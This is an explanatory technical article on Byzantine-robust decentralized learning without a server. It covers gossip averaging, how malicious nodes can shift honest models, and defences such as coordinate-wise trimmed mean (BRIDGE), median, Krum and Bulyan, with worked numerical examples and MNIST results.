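# Byzantine-robust decentralized learning without a server: coordinate-wise screening, clipping and distance-based filtering

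## Training without a server, and what a malicious neighbour can do

Decentralized learning trains a model on data spread over many machines, with no central server. Each machine, or node, keeps its own copy of the model, improves it on its own data, and averages it with the copies that a few other nodes send. Nodes share their models but not their data. In federated learning, which is more familiar, a server collects every node's updates and sends back a combined model, so a crash or break-in at the server takes down the whole system. Some settings have no natural place for a server, and *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) gives networks of self-driving cars and robot swarms as examples.

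Speed is another reason to drop the server. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, pointed out that a server must exchange messages with all n nodes in every round, while a node in a decentralized network exchanges them only with its neighbours. On a ring, each node has two neighbours, however large the ring is. In the paper's tests on up to 112 GPUs, the decentralized method ran up to ten times faster than well-optimized centralized ones when the network was slow.

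Without a server, no trusted party checks what the nodes send. An honest node follows the protocol, while a Byzantine node may send anything, through malfunction or malice. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger whether to attack a city, although some of them are traitors. Similarly, an honest node in a learning network must try to learn only from its honest neighbours without being told which ones they are.

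### One round of training

The standard method is decentralized stochastic gradient descent. A model is a list of numbers, the parameter vector $x_i$ that node $i$ holds. In round $t$, node $i$ draws a small random batch of its own data and computes the gradient $g_i(x_i^t)$, the direction in which its error on that batch rises fastest. It then steps the other way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets:

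$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - \eta\, g_i(x_i^t)$$

The half in the superscript marks a model partway through the round. Node $i$ now sends this model to its neighbours, receives theirs, and takes a weighted average of the lot, its own included:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j^{t+1/2}$$

The mixing weight $w_{ij}$ is the weight node $i$ gives to node $j$. It is zero where there is no link, and each node's weights, including the one for itself, sum to 1.

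Lian and colleagues reverse the two steps and average first, which lets a node compute its gradient while it waits for messages. They note that their analysis holds in either order, but the order matters for one later result.

Without the gradient step, the update is gossip averaging, $x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j^t$, in which the nodes only try to agree on the average of their starting values. Most defences against Byzantine nodes replace the weighted sum with another function, called an aggregation rule.

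### Weights, connectivity and disagreement

In a network of three nodes in a line, A–B–C, B has two neighbours (its degree is 2) and A and C have one each. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, a common way to choose the weights for averaging, gives the link between $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/(\max(d_i, d_j)+1)$, where $d$ is the degree, and leaves each node the remainder for itself. Both links here get 1/3, so A and C keep 2/3 for themselves and B keeps 1/3. If these weights are written as a matrix with one row per node, every row and every column sums to 1. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic, and averaging with it preserves the mean of the network. For example, if the nodes hold 0, 3 and 6, after one round they hold 1, 3 and 5, and the mean is still 3.

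Plain averaging can lose this property. If each node took the average of its own value and its neighbours' values, the rows would still sum to 1 but the columns would not, because A and C would each give B a weight of one half. Starting from 0, 6 and 0, with a mean of 2, the nodes would move to 3, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.67. The mean would shift towards the starting value of B, the best-connected node, even though every node was honest.

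The consensus error is the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean. For the values 0, 3 and 6 it is 6, and after the Metropolis–Hastings round it is 2.67. The unsquared distance falls by a third per round, so the network's spectral gap $\gamma$ is 1/3. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) defines $\gamma$ so that one round leaves at most $1-\gamma$ times the previous distance from the mean. A disconnected network has $\gamma = 0$. A fully connected network with equal weights has $\gamma = 1$ and reaches the average in a single round, as *Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) notes. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the nodes approach agreement exponentially fast, at a rate that *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) also ties to the spectral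 gap.

Papers do not all compute $\gamma$ the same way. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) uses the ratio of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix to the largest. This ratio is also 1/3 for the three nodes in a line, but the two definitions can give different values on other graphs. A single number may also understate how well a network converges. According to *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (2026), Takezawa and colleagues have shown that convergence bounds based on the spectral gap alone can be far too pessimistic, and that the full set of eigenvalues gives a more detailed picture.

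When some nodes are Byzantine, the relevant graph is the honest subgraph, which is left after removing every Byzantine node and its links. In the line A–B–C, A and B can still reach each other if C is Byzantine, but if B is Byzantine, A and C have no honest route between them, $\gamma$ is 0, and no aggregation rule can help. He and colleagues therefore assume that the honest subgraph is connected. To compute its spectral gap, they take the weight each honest node gave to Byzantine neighbours and add it to the weight that node gives itself, which yields a doubly stochastic matrix for the honest nodes. This matrix is used only in proofs, since an honest node would need to know which nodes are Byzantine to construct it.

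Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when all nodes draw independently from the same distribution, for example when every car in a fleet samples the same mix of streets. They are non-IID when, for example, one car drives only in snow and another only in the desert. Heterogeneity, written $\zeta^2$, bounds how far the honest nodes' local gradients differ from their average because their data differ. For example, if a model has one parameter $x$ and two honest nodes have gradients $x - 1$ and $x + 1$, their losses are lowest at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The average gradient is $x$, each node's gradient differs from it by 1, and $\zeta^2 = 1$. With IID data, the expected gradients are equal and $\zeta^2 = 0$.

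In every training round, local steps on heterogeneous data move the models apart, and averaging over the network's connections brings them closer together. *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025) derives a bound on the consensus error that grows with gradient noise and heterogeneity and shrinks exponentially with the number of averaging rounds between gradient steps. In the line of three nodes, averaging three times instead of once would reduce the error from 6 to about 0.53.

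### What the attacker can and cannot do

Research in this field deliberately assumes a strong attacker. He and colleagues let the Byzantine nodes collude and know the data, algorithm and models of every honest node. The Byzantine nodes cannot, however, change anything inside an honest node or tamper with messages between two honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues assume the same adversary and specify that a Byzantine node may send a different model to each neighbour, which matters especially without a server. If it sends 0.41 to one neighbour and 9.0 to another, and those two share no link, they cannot directly compare what they received. Real attackers will rarely know this much, but a guarantee that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against one who knows less. Analyses of aggregation rules set aside the separate problem of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker floods the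 network with fake identities.

Since a Byzantine node can tailor every message, the number of such nodes is a poor measure of the danger. One with heavy links to every other node can do more harm than many with light links. He and colleagues instead define $\delta_i$ as the total mixing weight of node $i$'s Byzantine neighbours and $\delta_{max}$ as the largest such total over all honest nodes. They later compare $\delta_{max}$ with $\gamma$ to measure how hard a network is to defend. A node that gives each of five neighbours and itself a weight of 1/6, and has one Byzantine neighbour, has $\delta_i = 1/6$. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, an attacker can inflate this figure by reporting a falsely low degree, but the weight it gets from node $i$ can never exceed $1/(d_i + 1)$.

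Other analyses instead assume an upper limit $b$ on the number of Byzantine nodes, though it is less clear how a node would choose a sensible value for $b$. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) identifies the number of attackers that each honest node could be exposed to as a key technical difficulty of the peer-to-peer setting. It also observes that existing robust methods generally depend on fully connected or at least dense networks, where communication grows as the square of the number of nodes, so the defence adds back much of the communication that decentralization was meant to avoid.

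Researchers disagree about whether removing the server makes learning less safe. In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) argue that the powers decentralization gives Byzantine users make it less robust than federated learning by design, regardless of the network or aggregation rule. For a fully connected network, however, He and colleagues derive a convergence rate with the same leading term as a state-of-the-art federated method, and they conclude that the trusted server can be removed without significantly slowing training. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues address the speed of training in the best-connected case, while Raynal and colleagues address what an attacker can bring about.

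### Why the network cannot simply vote

Without a server, each node could collect everybody's model and go with what most nodes report. Something close to this works in a fully connected, synchronous network. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) replaces the server with exact Byzantine agreement, a protocol of repeated message exchange after which all honest nodes hold the same set of vectors. Each honest node can then run the same aggregation and get the same result. Such protocols are still subject to a limit proved by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, who showed that agreement is impossible unless more than two-thirds of the nodes are honest.

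Voting is harder when some nodes are not directly linked, because a distant node's ballot reaches node $i$ only through other nodes, any of which might alter it. Digital signatures would prevent this, but He and colleagues object that the necessary key infrastructure is very inefficient, with quadratic communication, and requires every node to have a unique identifier known to all the others. A simple majority also works when the honest nodes already agree, but during training they hold different models, so no single vector would win.

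The same paper proves that no method can be reliable on a badly connected network. In one such network, there are two groups, A and B, each with $n$ honest nodes that are all linked to one another. A single link joins A to B, and one Byzantine node has a link to each group. Every node in A holds the value 0.

Suppose that every node in B also holds 0, and that the Byzantine node poses as the gateway to a third group, built just like B, whose nodes all hold 1. The true average is then 0. If instead B's nodes all hold 1 and the invented group holds 0, the true average is 0.5. Group A receives the same messages in both cases, from one neighbouring group of zeros and one of ones, so its answer must be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

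The invented nodes never obtain links of their own and exist only in messages that the Byzantine node claims to pass on. The attack needs only this one node among $2n+1$, so an honest majority of any size gives no protection.

### One attacker, several hops away

Plain averaging breaks down under much simpler attacks. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the paper that introduced the defence known as UBAR, open with a theorem about a single attacker in a network where each node takes the equal-weight average of its own model and its neighbours'. The attacker wants to shift the model of some target node by a vector $\hat{x}$ of its own choosing. The target need not be a neighbour. Let it be $\tau$ hops away, and let $i_1, \dots, i_\tau$ be the nodes along the shortest path, the last of them being the target. The attacker then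 sends, once,

$$x_{honest} + \hat{x}\prod_{s=1}^{\tau}(d_{i_s}+1)$$

where $x_{honest}$ is the model it would have sent had it behaved. After $\tau$ rounds the target's model is off by exactly $\hat{x}$.

The proof is by induction on the number of hops. Suppose the target is two hops from the attacker and every node has degree 5. Each honest node averages six models, so anything the attacker adds to one of them is divided by six. To shift the target by $\hat{x}$, the attacker adds $6 \times 6 \times \hat{x} = 36\hat{x}$ to its message. After one round the honest node in between is off by $6\hat{x}$. It sends its model to the target, which is off by $\hat{x}$ after the next round. To move one of the target's parameters by 0.5, the attacker adds 18 to that parameter in its message, which shifts it by 3 at the intermediate node.

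The proof assumes a single path between attacker and target. With two equally short paths through nodes of the same degree, the target would move by $2\hat{x}$, but an attacker who knows the network can divide by two. The proof also assumes that nodes average first and then apply a gradient computed at their old model. If they take the gradient step before sending, as in the two equations above, the intermediate node computes its next gradient at a model that is already wrong, and what it forwards is no longer exactly $6\hat{x}$ off. An omniscient attacker could allow for much of that too. The exact formula therefore depends somewhat on these assumptions, but the conclusion that distance gives no protection seems safe. Gaucher and colleagues start from the premise that any Byzantine neighbour can drive the plain gossip update to any value, after which the error spreads. *Decentralized Ranking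 Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) likewise states that an adversary can shift the final consensus regardless of the communication graph.

Still, a node that runs any check on the messages it receives would have a fair chance of noticing one inflated 36 times, so a serious attacker has reason to send something less extreme.

### A running example

A one-parameter example lets the reader compare defences by hand. Node $i$ holds 0.50. Four honest neighbours hold 0.40, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.61, and a fifth neighbour is Byzantine. All six weights are 1/6, and there are no gradient steps. The attacker sends either 9.0, a crude attack, or 0.41, which is hidden because it lies within the range of the honest values.

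If node $i$ could identify the attacker and moved the attacker's weight to itself, as in He and colleagues' matrix for the honest subgraph, its average would be $(2 \times 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.48 + 0.55 + 0.61)/6 = 0.507$. Plain averaging gives 1.923 under the crude attack, more than three times the largest honest value, and 0.492 under the hidden attack. In both cases the shift from 0.507 equals the attacker's weight times the gap between its message and node $i$'s own model, which is $(9.0 - 0.50)/6 \approx 1.417$ for the crude attack and $(0.41 - 0.50)/6 = -0.015$ for the hidden one.

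A shift of 0.015 is harmless in a single round, but the attacker can repeat it. Yang and colleagues describe a "lazy" strategy in which a Byzantine node sends the same value in every round while the honest nodes keep averaging, until the whole network converges to the false value. If the six nodes in the example were all linked, every honest node would stand at 0.492 after one round and at 0.423 after ten more, most of the way to the attacker's 0.41, even though no message ever left the honest range. Two lazy attackers sending different values would keep the honest nodes from agreeing. In real training, the gradient steps counteract this drift, which is why published attacks such as ALIE and IPM choose their small deviations more carefully.

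Plain averaging also fails during training, at least against attackers who make no effort to hide. Yang and colleagues trained a one-layer network with 7,840 parameters to recognize handwritten digits on 20 nodes, where each pair of nodes was linked with probability 1/2. Two of the 20 were Byzantine and sent random numbers between −1 and 0 for every parameter. Yang and colleagues report that decentralized gradient descent with plain averaging "completely falls apart", while several versions that screened the incoming models stayed close to their accuracy without attackers. They chose this attack after comparing the impact of several published strategies on their set-up, but they do not claim that it is the most potent one in every decentralized setting. This 2019 result leaves open how well screening works against other attacks.

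The three main replacements for the plain average are screening, clipping and distance-based filtering. For each coordinate of the model, screening drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest received values and averages the rest. Clipping keeps every neighbour's model in the average, but if a model is farther from the node's own than a fixed distance, the clipping radius, it is first pulled back to that distance. Distance-based filtering discards whole models that are far from a reference, usually the node's own model, before averaging.

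## Trimming each coordinate: from resilient consensus to BRIDGE (2013–2022)

Screening grew out of scalar consensus, a simpler problem than learning. Each node holds one number, and the honest nodes try to agree on a value within the range of their starting numbers. LeBlanc and colleagues published an influential solution in 2013, which assumes that each honest node has at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours. In every round, a node discards the $F$ largest of the received numbers above its own and the $F$ smallest of those below. If a side has fewer than $F$ numbers, the node discards all of them. It then averages the rest with its own number.

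The filter works by counting, without identifying attackers. If a Byzantine number larger than the node's own survives, the node must have discarded $F$ numbers at least as large. At most $F-1$ of those can be Byzantine, so at least one came from an honest neighbour. The surviving number therefore lies between the node's own and an honest neighbour's, which limits the harm it can do.

Su and Vaidya (2016) extended the filter from agreement to optimization. Each node now has its own loss, a function of one variable, and the nodes look for the value that minimizes the average loss. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, studied the same problem and proved that a carefully designed attack can defeat any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when all nodes are honest. This is because an attacker can follow the protocol with an invented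 loss. The other nodes see exactly what they would see from an honest node with unusual data, so if the invented loss is lowest at 100, an algorithm that never ignores honest data must move towards 100.

The filter's guarantee is weaker than exact optimality. Under a suitable graph condition and with shrinking gradient steps, the honest nodes end up between the smallest and largest minimizers of their own losses, whatever the attackers do. If two honest nodes have losses minimized at −1 and 1, they end up within that interval, but not necessarily at the best compromise, 0.

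The graph condition is called robustness. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. If every node in such a graph loses up to $r-1$ incoming links, at least one node can still reach all the others. Since the filter ignores at most $2F$ neighbours per node, information can still spread through a $(2F+1)$-robust graph. Sundaram and Gharesifard also show that the result can be far from optimal if the graph contains a large group of nodes in which each outside node has at most $F$ neighbours. Any such group could consist entirely of attackers, so a resilient algorithm must be able to disregard it even when it is honest. Finding the size of the largest such group is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on every large graph.

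### From one number to many

The scalar results do not carry over directly to machine-learning models, which have thousands of parameters or more. Yang and Bajwa (2017) list two obstacles in *ByRDiE*. Existing methods for agreeing on vectors needed neighbourhoods whose size grew linearly with the number of parameters, so the digit classifier with 7,840 parameters would have required thousands of neighbours per node. The scalar optimization methods minimized only some weighted combination of the honest losses, and attackers could influence the weights.

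Running the scalar filter separately on each coordinate removes the first obstacle, but as *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions* (2020) points out, it guarantees only a point inside the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the honest minimizers. If two honest losses are lowest at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box is the unit square. The nodes could then agree on (1, 0), which is not on the line segment between the two minimizers, even though each of its coordinates matches that of an honest minimizer.

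Yang and Bajwa avoid the second obstacle by assuming IID data. With enough samples from the same distribution, all honest nodes have nearly the same loss, so the minimizer of a weighted combination of their losses barely depends on the weights, which the attackers can influence.

Their algorithm, ByRDiE (Byzantine-resilient distributed coordinate descent), splits training into a long series of one-variable problems. Starting with the first parameter, each node sends its current value, screens the values it receives, averages those that remain with its own, and takes a gradient step in that parameter alone. After repeating this a set number of times, the nodes move on to the second parameter, and so on through the last, and then start the next pass.

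This order makes ByRDiE slow. The gradient for one parameter depends on the current values of all the others, so the nodes handle the parameters one after another. Even with a single repetition per parameter, one pass over the 7,840-parameter classifier takes 7,840 rounds of messages. The messages are tiny and together amount to sending the model once, but each node has to compute a new gradient and wait for messages in every round.

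### BRIDGE, line by line

Yang and Bajwa removed this bottleneck in *BRIDGE* (Byzantine-resilient decentralized gradient descent, 2019) by updating all parameters at once. Fang joined them for the 2022 journal version, which added screening rules and a result for nonconvex losses.

In each round, every honest node broadcasts its full model and receives its neighbours' models. It then handles each coordinate $k$ separately. Among the received values, it drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest and averages the rest with its own:

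$$[y_i^t]_k = \frac{1}{n_i - 2b + 1}\Big([x_i^t]_k + \sum_{j \in C_i^k} [x_j^t]_k\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, and $C_i^k$ is the set of neighbours that survive in coordinate $k$. The node finishes the round with a gradient step on its own data:

$$x_i^{t+1} = y_i^t - \eta_t \nabla f_i(x_i^t)$$

The function $f_i$ is the average loss over all of node $i$'s data, so the analysed version doesn't use random batches. The node computes the gradient at the model it held before screening, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$.

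Unlike the filter of LeBlanc and colleagues, BRIDGE trims both ends of the received values regardless of where the node's own value lies. It always keeps the node's own value, and it needs at least $2b+1$ neighbours so that at least one received value survives. A neighbour's values can survive in some coordinates and be trimmed in others, so the combined model may not resemble any single neighbour's. The node keeps no record of which neighbours it has trimmed, so one that malfunctions temporarily regains its influence as soon as it recovers.

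In the running example, node $i$ holds 0.50, its four honest neighbours hold 0.40, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.61, and $b = 1$. When the crude attacker sends 9.0, node $i$ drops 9.0 and 0.40 and averages 0.48, 0.55, 0.61 and its own 0.50, which gives 0.535, compared with 1.923 for plain averaging. Against the hidden attacker, it drops 0.40 and 0.61, keeps the attacker's 0.41, and gets 0.485.

Whatever number the attacker sends, node $i$ ends up between 0.4825 and 0.535, compared with 0.507 without an attack. But the hidden attack moves node $i$ slightly farther from 0.507 than it did under plain averaging, where the result was 0.492. This happens because trimming removes two honest values, which raises the weight of the attacker's number in the average from a sixth to a quarter. Trimming limits the damage from extreme messages but gives somewhat more influence to an attacker who stays within the honest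 range.

The cap holds only if $b$ is large enough. If the neighbour with 0.61 also turned Byzantine and both attackers sent 9.0, node $i$ would drop only one of them and move to 2.63. Yang and Bajwa note that $b$ can be any upper bound on the number of attackers, but each increase of $b$ by one requires two more neighbours and discards two more values.

### What the network must look like

Having $2b+1$ neighbours per node is necessary for BRIDGE but not sufficient. The proof needs a stronger condition, which concerns reduced graphs. A reduced graph is what remains after removing all Byzantine nodes with their links, and then up to $b$ more incoming links from each honest node. Links are directed, so the link from node 2 to node 1 can be removed while the link from node 1 to node 2 stays. Every reduced graph must contain a source component of at least $b+1$ nodes, meaning a group in which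 each member can reach every other node in the graph along the remaining links.

The additional removals represent honest values lost to trimming. When node $i$ dropped 9.0 in the example, it also had to drop 0.40, an honest neighbour's value, for that round. An attacker can cause up to $b$ such losses at each node and can partly control which honest values are lost. The condition requires that information from at least $b+1$ honest nodes still reaches every honest node.

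A fully connected network of four nodes satisfies the condition with $b = 1$. If one node is Byzantine, each of the other three has two honest neighbours and still listens to one after losing the other. Whichever neighbour each node loses, at least two of the three can reach both of the others. This agrees with the limit of Lamport, Shostak and Pease, under which a network needs at least four nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node.

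The six nodes below fail, also with $b = 1$:

```
       A1 ----------- B1
      /  \           /  \
    A2 -- A3 ----- B3 -- B2
     |                    |
     +--------------------+
```

Every node has three neighbours, the minimum for BRIDGE, and the graph stays connected when any one node is removed. But each node has only one link to the other triangle. A reduced graph may lack all of these links, and then no node can reach both triangles. Even with no attacker, if the A nodes hold 0 and the B nodes hold 1, each node trims away the only value it receives from the other triangle, and the two triangles never agree.

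The condition is hard to check on a larger network. One could in principle go through every reduced graph, but a network of 50 nodes with about 24 honest neighbours each and $b = 2$ has more than $10^{100}$ of them. Yang and Bajwa, like Fang and colleagues, call efficient checking an open problem. Fang and colleagues instead rely on their experience that Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability, often satisfy the condition if every node has more than $2b$ neighbours. The six-node graph shows that this rule of thumb can fail on graphs with more structure, and real networks often have similar separate clusters.

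Yang and Bajwa concede that the requirement is stringent. It covers the worst case, in which all the attackers are neighbors of a single node. To them, such a requirement seems unavoidable when each node screens only what it receives.

### Why the honest nodes converge

BRIDGE's convergence theorem requires this graph condition, IID data and no more Byzantine nodes than the chosen $b$. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a fixed parabola and so has a single minimum. The loss and its gradients must also be bounded, and the gradients must not change abruptly between nearby models.

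The first step of the proof is to rewrite the update using only honest nodes' values. If a Byzantine value survives trimming in some coordinate, then an honest neighbour's value above it and another below it were trimmed, so the Byzantine value can be written as a weighted average of those two. In the hidden attack, for example, 0.41 equals about 0.952 times 0.40 plus 0.048 times 0.61. Node $i$'s result, 0.485, is therefore also a weighted average of honest values only, in which the attacker has in effect set the weight of 0.40 to 0.238 and the weight of 0.61 to 0.012.

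Each round thus amounts to a weighted average among honest nodes, with weights that the attackers partly control and that may differ by coordinate and by round. Under the reduced-graph condition, many such rounds together approach a single weighted average that is the same at every honest node, with non-negative weights $\alpha$ that sum to 1. The gradient steps can push the models apart, but they shrink over time, so averaging still makes all honest models converge to a common moving point $v(t)$. This part of the proof requires neither IID data nor convexity.

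What remains is to show that $v(t)$ approaches $x^*$, the model with the lowest expected loss. For this, Fang and colleagues follow four distances:

- The distance from each honest model to $v(t)$ vanishes, as just explained.
- The honest nodes compute their gradients at their own models and not at $v(t)$. The resulting error is at most proportional to the first distance and vanishes with it.
- They compute these gradients on $N$ samples each and not on the whole distribution. The resulting error in a single step shrinks with the learning rate, but over many steps the errors add up to a remainder that falls only as $N$ grows.
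- An exact gradient step on the expected loss brings $v(t)$ closer to $x^*$ by a fixed proportion, which depends on the learning rate and on the curvature $\lambda$ of the loss.

Adding these up, they prove that with high probability every honest model eventually comes within any chosen distance of $x^*$ that exceeds the remainder. For a model with $d$ parameters, the remainder is of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d\,\lVert\alpha_m\rVert^2}{N}}$$

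where $\alpha_m$ is the most uneven set of weights that occurs during training, and a logarithmic factor is left out. If 48 honest nodes all counted equally, $\lVert\alpha_m\rVert^2$ would be 1/48, and each node would learn as much as if it had 48 times its own data. If only three of them counted, the gain would shrink to a factor of three. Cooperation therefore helps, but how much depends on weights that nobody knows in advance.

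The theorem's bound on disagreement proves that the nodes will agree, but it is far too loose to predict when. It contains the number of reduced graphs in an exponent, and for four fully linked nodes with one attacker, it guarantees that disagreement halves only after about $10^{18}$ rounds. A direct calculation for this network shows that, without gradient steps, the spread of the honest values in each coordinate at least halves every round, whatever the attacker sends.

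The theorem also depends heavily on IID data. In the example with two honest nodes whose gradients are $x - 1$ and $x + 1$, the average loss is lowest at 0. If the attackers shift the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum of the weighted loss moves to 0.8. With IID data and many samples, the two gradients would be nearly the same and the shift would hardly matter. With non-IID data, the nodes may also never settle. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe how all nodes can move back and forth between two minimizers if the weights alternate between two patterns and stay in each for long enough. The nodes agree with one another throughout, but the model they agree on keeps changing and may be poor.

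One line of research drops the IID assumption and accepts a weaker guarantee. In *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions*, the nodes first agree on a reference point by coordinate-wise consensus. During training, each node discards the models farthest from that point, then those with extreme values in any coordinate. Fang and colleagues object that this method lacks convergence rates and tolerates far fewer attackers as models grow. A later paper, *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024), computes the reference point during training and proves that the honest models converge to a definite region, without making statistical assumptions or requiring the local losses to be similar. Attackers can still influence where in that region the models end up.

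### Two assumptions that clash

Two of BRIDGE's 2019 conditions can both hold only if the model is restricted to a bounded region. A strongly convex loss grows at least as fast as the squared distance from its minimum, so neither the loss nor its gradient can be bounded over the whole space. For example, the loss $x^2/2$ exceeds any limit for large enough $x$.

Yang and Bajwa had avoided the problem in ByRDiE by requiring the loss to be bounded only inside a fixed box around the starting point and showing that the models never leave the box.

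In the 2022 version of BRIDGE, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounded-loss condition fails as written for common regularized losses, which add a penalty on large parameters to the error on the data. They reply that the proof needs a bound only on the part that depends on the data. That alone is not enough, because the error on the data can also grow without limit as the parameters grow, as it does for the squared hinge loss in their own experiments. More convincingly, they show that if the honest nodes start close enough to $x^*$, their models stay within a certain radius of it throughout training, and all the conditions can hold at once within that radius.

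The proof is still somewhat loose, because the radius depends on the bound on the gradients, and that bound grows with the radius. Small enough early steps should make the two consistent, since the terms that contain the gradient bound shrink with the learning rate. But those terms also contain the very large constants from the consensus bound, so the proof could require extremely small steps. This gap affects the theorem more than the algorithm, which people run with ordinary learning rates.

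The 2022 version also covers some nonconvex losses, including those of neural networks. It requires the expected loss to be strongly convex only in a large enough neighbourhood of each stationary point (a point where its gradient is zero). If the honest nodes start close enough to one of these points, BRIDGE converges to it at the same rate as in the convex case.

Read literally, the local condition rules out saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Neural networks have many saddle points, but the argument seems to need the condition only around the point near which training starts. Even so, the result is about staying near a good solution and doesn't cover finding one, which is mostly what training a neural network involves. Fang and colleagues mention another trimmed-mean method for nonconvex losses, ICwTM, whose nodes exchange gradients as well as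 models. It needs at least twice as much communication as BRIDGE and the same starting model at every node.

### Median, Krum and Bulyan

The rest of BRIDGE does not depend on how a node screens, so the 2022 version is a framework with four screening rules. The variant that uses the trimmed mean is called BRIDGE-T. The other three rules had all appeared in earlier work on learning with a server, and BRIDGE uses them to combine models instead of gradients.

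BRIDGE-M takes the coordinate-wise median. In each coordinate, the node sorts the received values together with its own and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. The method does not require $b$ as an input.

BRIDGE-K uses Krum, which selects one neighbour's whole model. For each neighbour, the node adds the distances from that neighbour's model to the $n_i - b - 2$ models closest to it. The node then adopts the model with the smallest sum. With five neighbours and $b = 1$, each sum includes the two smallest distances. The idea is that a model in the middle of a dense cluster is probably honest.

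BRIDGE-B uses Bulyan, which combines Krum with the trimmed mean. The node runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the neighbour it selects each time, until it has chosen $n_i - 2b$ neighbours, and then applies the trimmed mean to their values. In the original version for $M$ nodes with a server, as Yang and colleagues describe it, selection keeps $M - 2b$ gradients and trimming keeps $M - 4b$ values per coordinate, so Bulyan discards twice as many values as the trimmed mean alone.

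The table compares the four rules and applies them to the running example. In the cost column, $n$ is the size of the largest neighbourhood and $d$ is the number of parameters.

| Rule | Neighbours needed | Computation per round | Crude attack (9.0) | Hidden attack (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (BRIDGE-T) | $2b+1$ | order $nd$ | 0.535 | 0.485 |
| Median (BRIDGE-M) | 1 | order $nd$ | 0.525 | 0.490 |
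| Krum (BRIDGE-K) | $b+3$ | order $n^2d$ | 0.480 | 0.410 |
| Bulyan (BRIDGE-B) | $\max(4b,\,3b+2)+1$ | order $n^2d$ | needs 6 neighbours | needs 6 neighbours |

Under the hidden attack, Krum adopts the attacker's model, 0.41, because the distances to its two closest models, 0.40 and 0.48, add up to 0.08, while the lowest sum for an honest model is 0.09. The attacker gets this low sum by placing its model next to that of an honest neighbour at the edge of the cluster. A single round with one parameter is weak evidence about training in general, but it illustrates the risk of relying on one neighbour's model, since no other models are averaged in to dilute a wrong choice.

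Only BRIDGE-T has a convergence proof. Fang and colleagues say each of the other rules would need its own analysis, so the evidence for them is experimental.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Fang and colleagues tested all four rules on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They spread the training images evenly over 50 nodes, linked each pair of nodes with probability 1/2, and made two or four randomly chosen nodes Byzantine. In every round, each Byzantine node sent a random vector to all its neighbours. The authors report checking that the networks met the reduced-graph condition for $b = 2$ or $b = 4$. Because a full check is hard, they may have checked only that every node had more than $2b$ neighbours, the condition they describe using to generate their graphs.

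The first model was a linear classifier. With no attackers, plain decentralized gradient descent and BRIDGE with the trimmed mean, median or Krum all reached an average accuracy of 88%. Bulyan's heavier screening lowered accuracy to 84%. Plain gradient descent failed with two attackers and did worse with four, while BRIDGE with any of the four screening rules still learned what the authors call "a relatively good model".

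They also ran ByRDiE against two attackers. It withstood the attack as BRIDGE-T did but took thousands of times longer to reach its final accuracy, about as expected for a model with thousands of parameters. They left ByRDiE out of the remaining tests because it was infeasible for larger models.

The second model was a small convolutional neural network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Without attackers, all methods reached between 92% and 95%. Under attack, plain averaging again failed, while all four versions of BRIDGE still learned. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that BRIDGE works for the nonconvex losses in their theorem. The experiment shows that BRIDGE can train a small neural network, but they did not verify that the network's loss meets the theorem's local condition or that the nodes started near a stationary point.

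The most informative tests used non-IID data, which the theorem does not cover. They compared BRIDGE-T with a method by Peng and Ling that penalizes disagreement between neighbours and does no trimming. In the extreme case, each node held images of a single digit, with five nodes per digit. In the moderate case, each node held two digits. Both methods did as well as with IID data in the moderate case with two or four attackers, and in the extreme case with none or two. With four attackers in the extreme case, both lost about 9 percentage points.

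Fang and colleagues attribute the loss to the data that the attackers withhold. In the worst case, all four attackers are among the five nodes that hold the same digit, and 80% of the images of that digit never enter training. Trimming could also be a cause, because a node that drops the four largest and four smallest values in each coordinate may drop the values from the few neighbours that hold a rare digit. But Peng and Ling's method, which does not trim, lost about as much, which favours Fang and colleagues' explanation. These tests therefore show no particular weakness of trimming on non-IID data, at least with up to four attackers among 50 nodes and a simple linear classifier.

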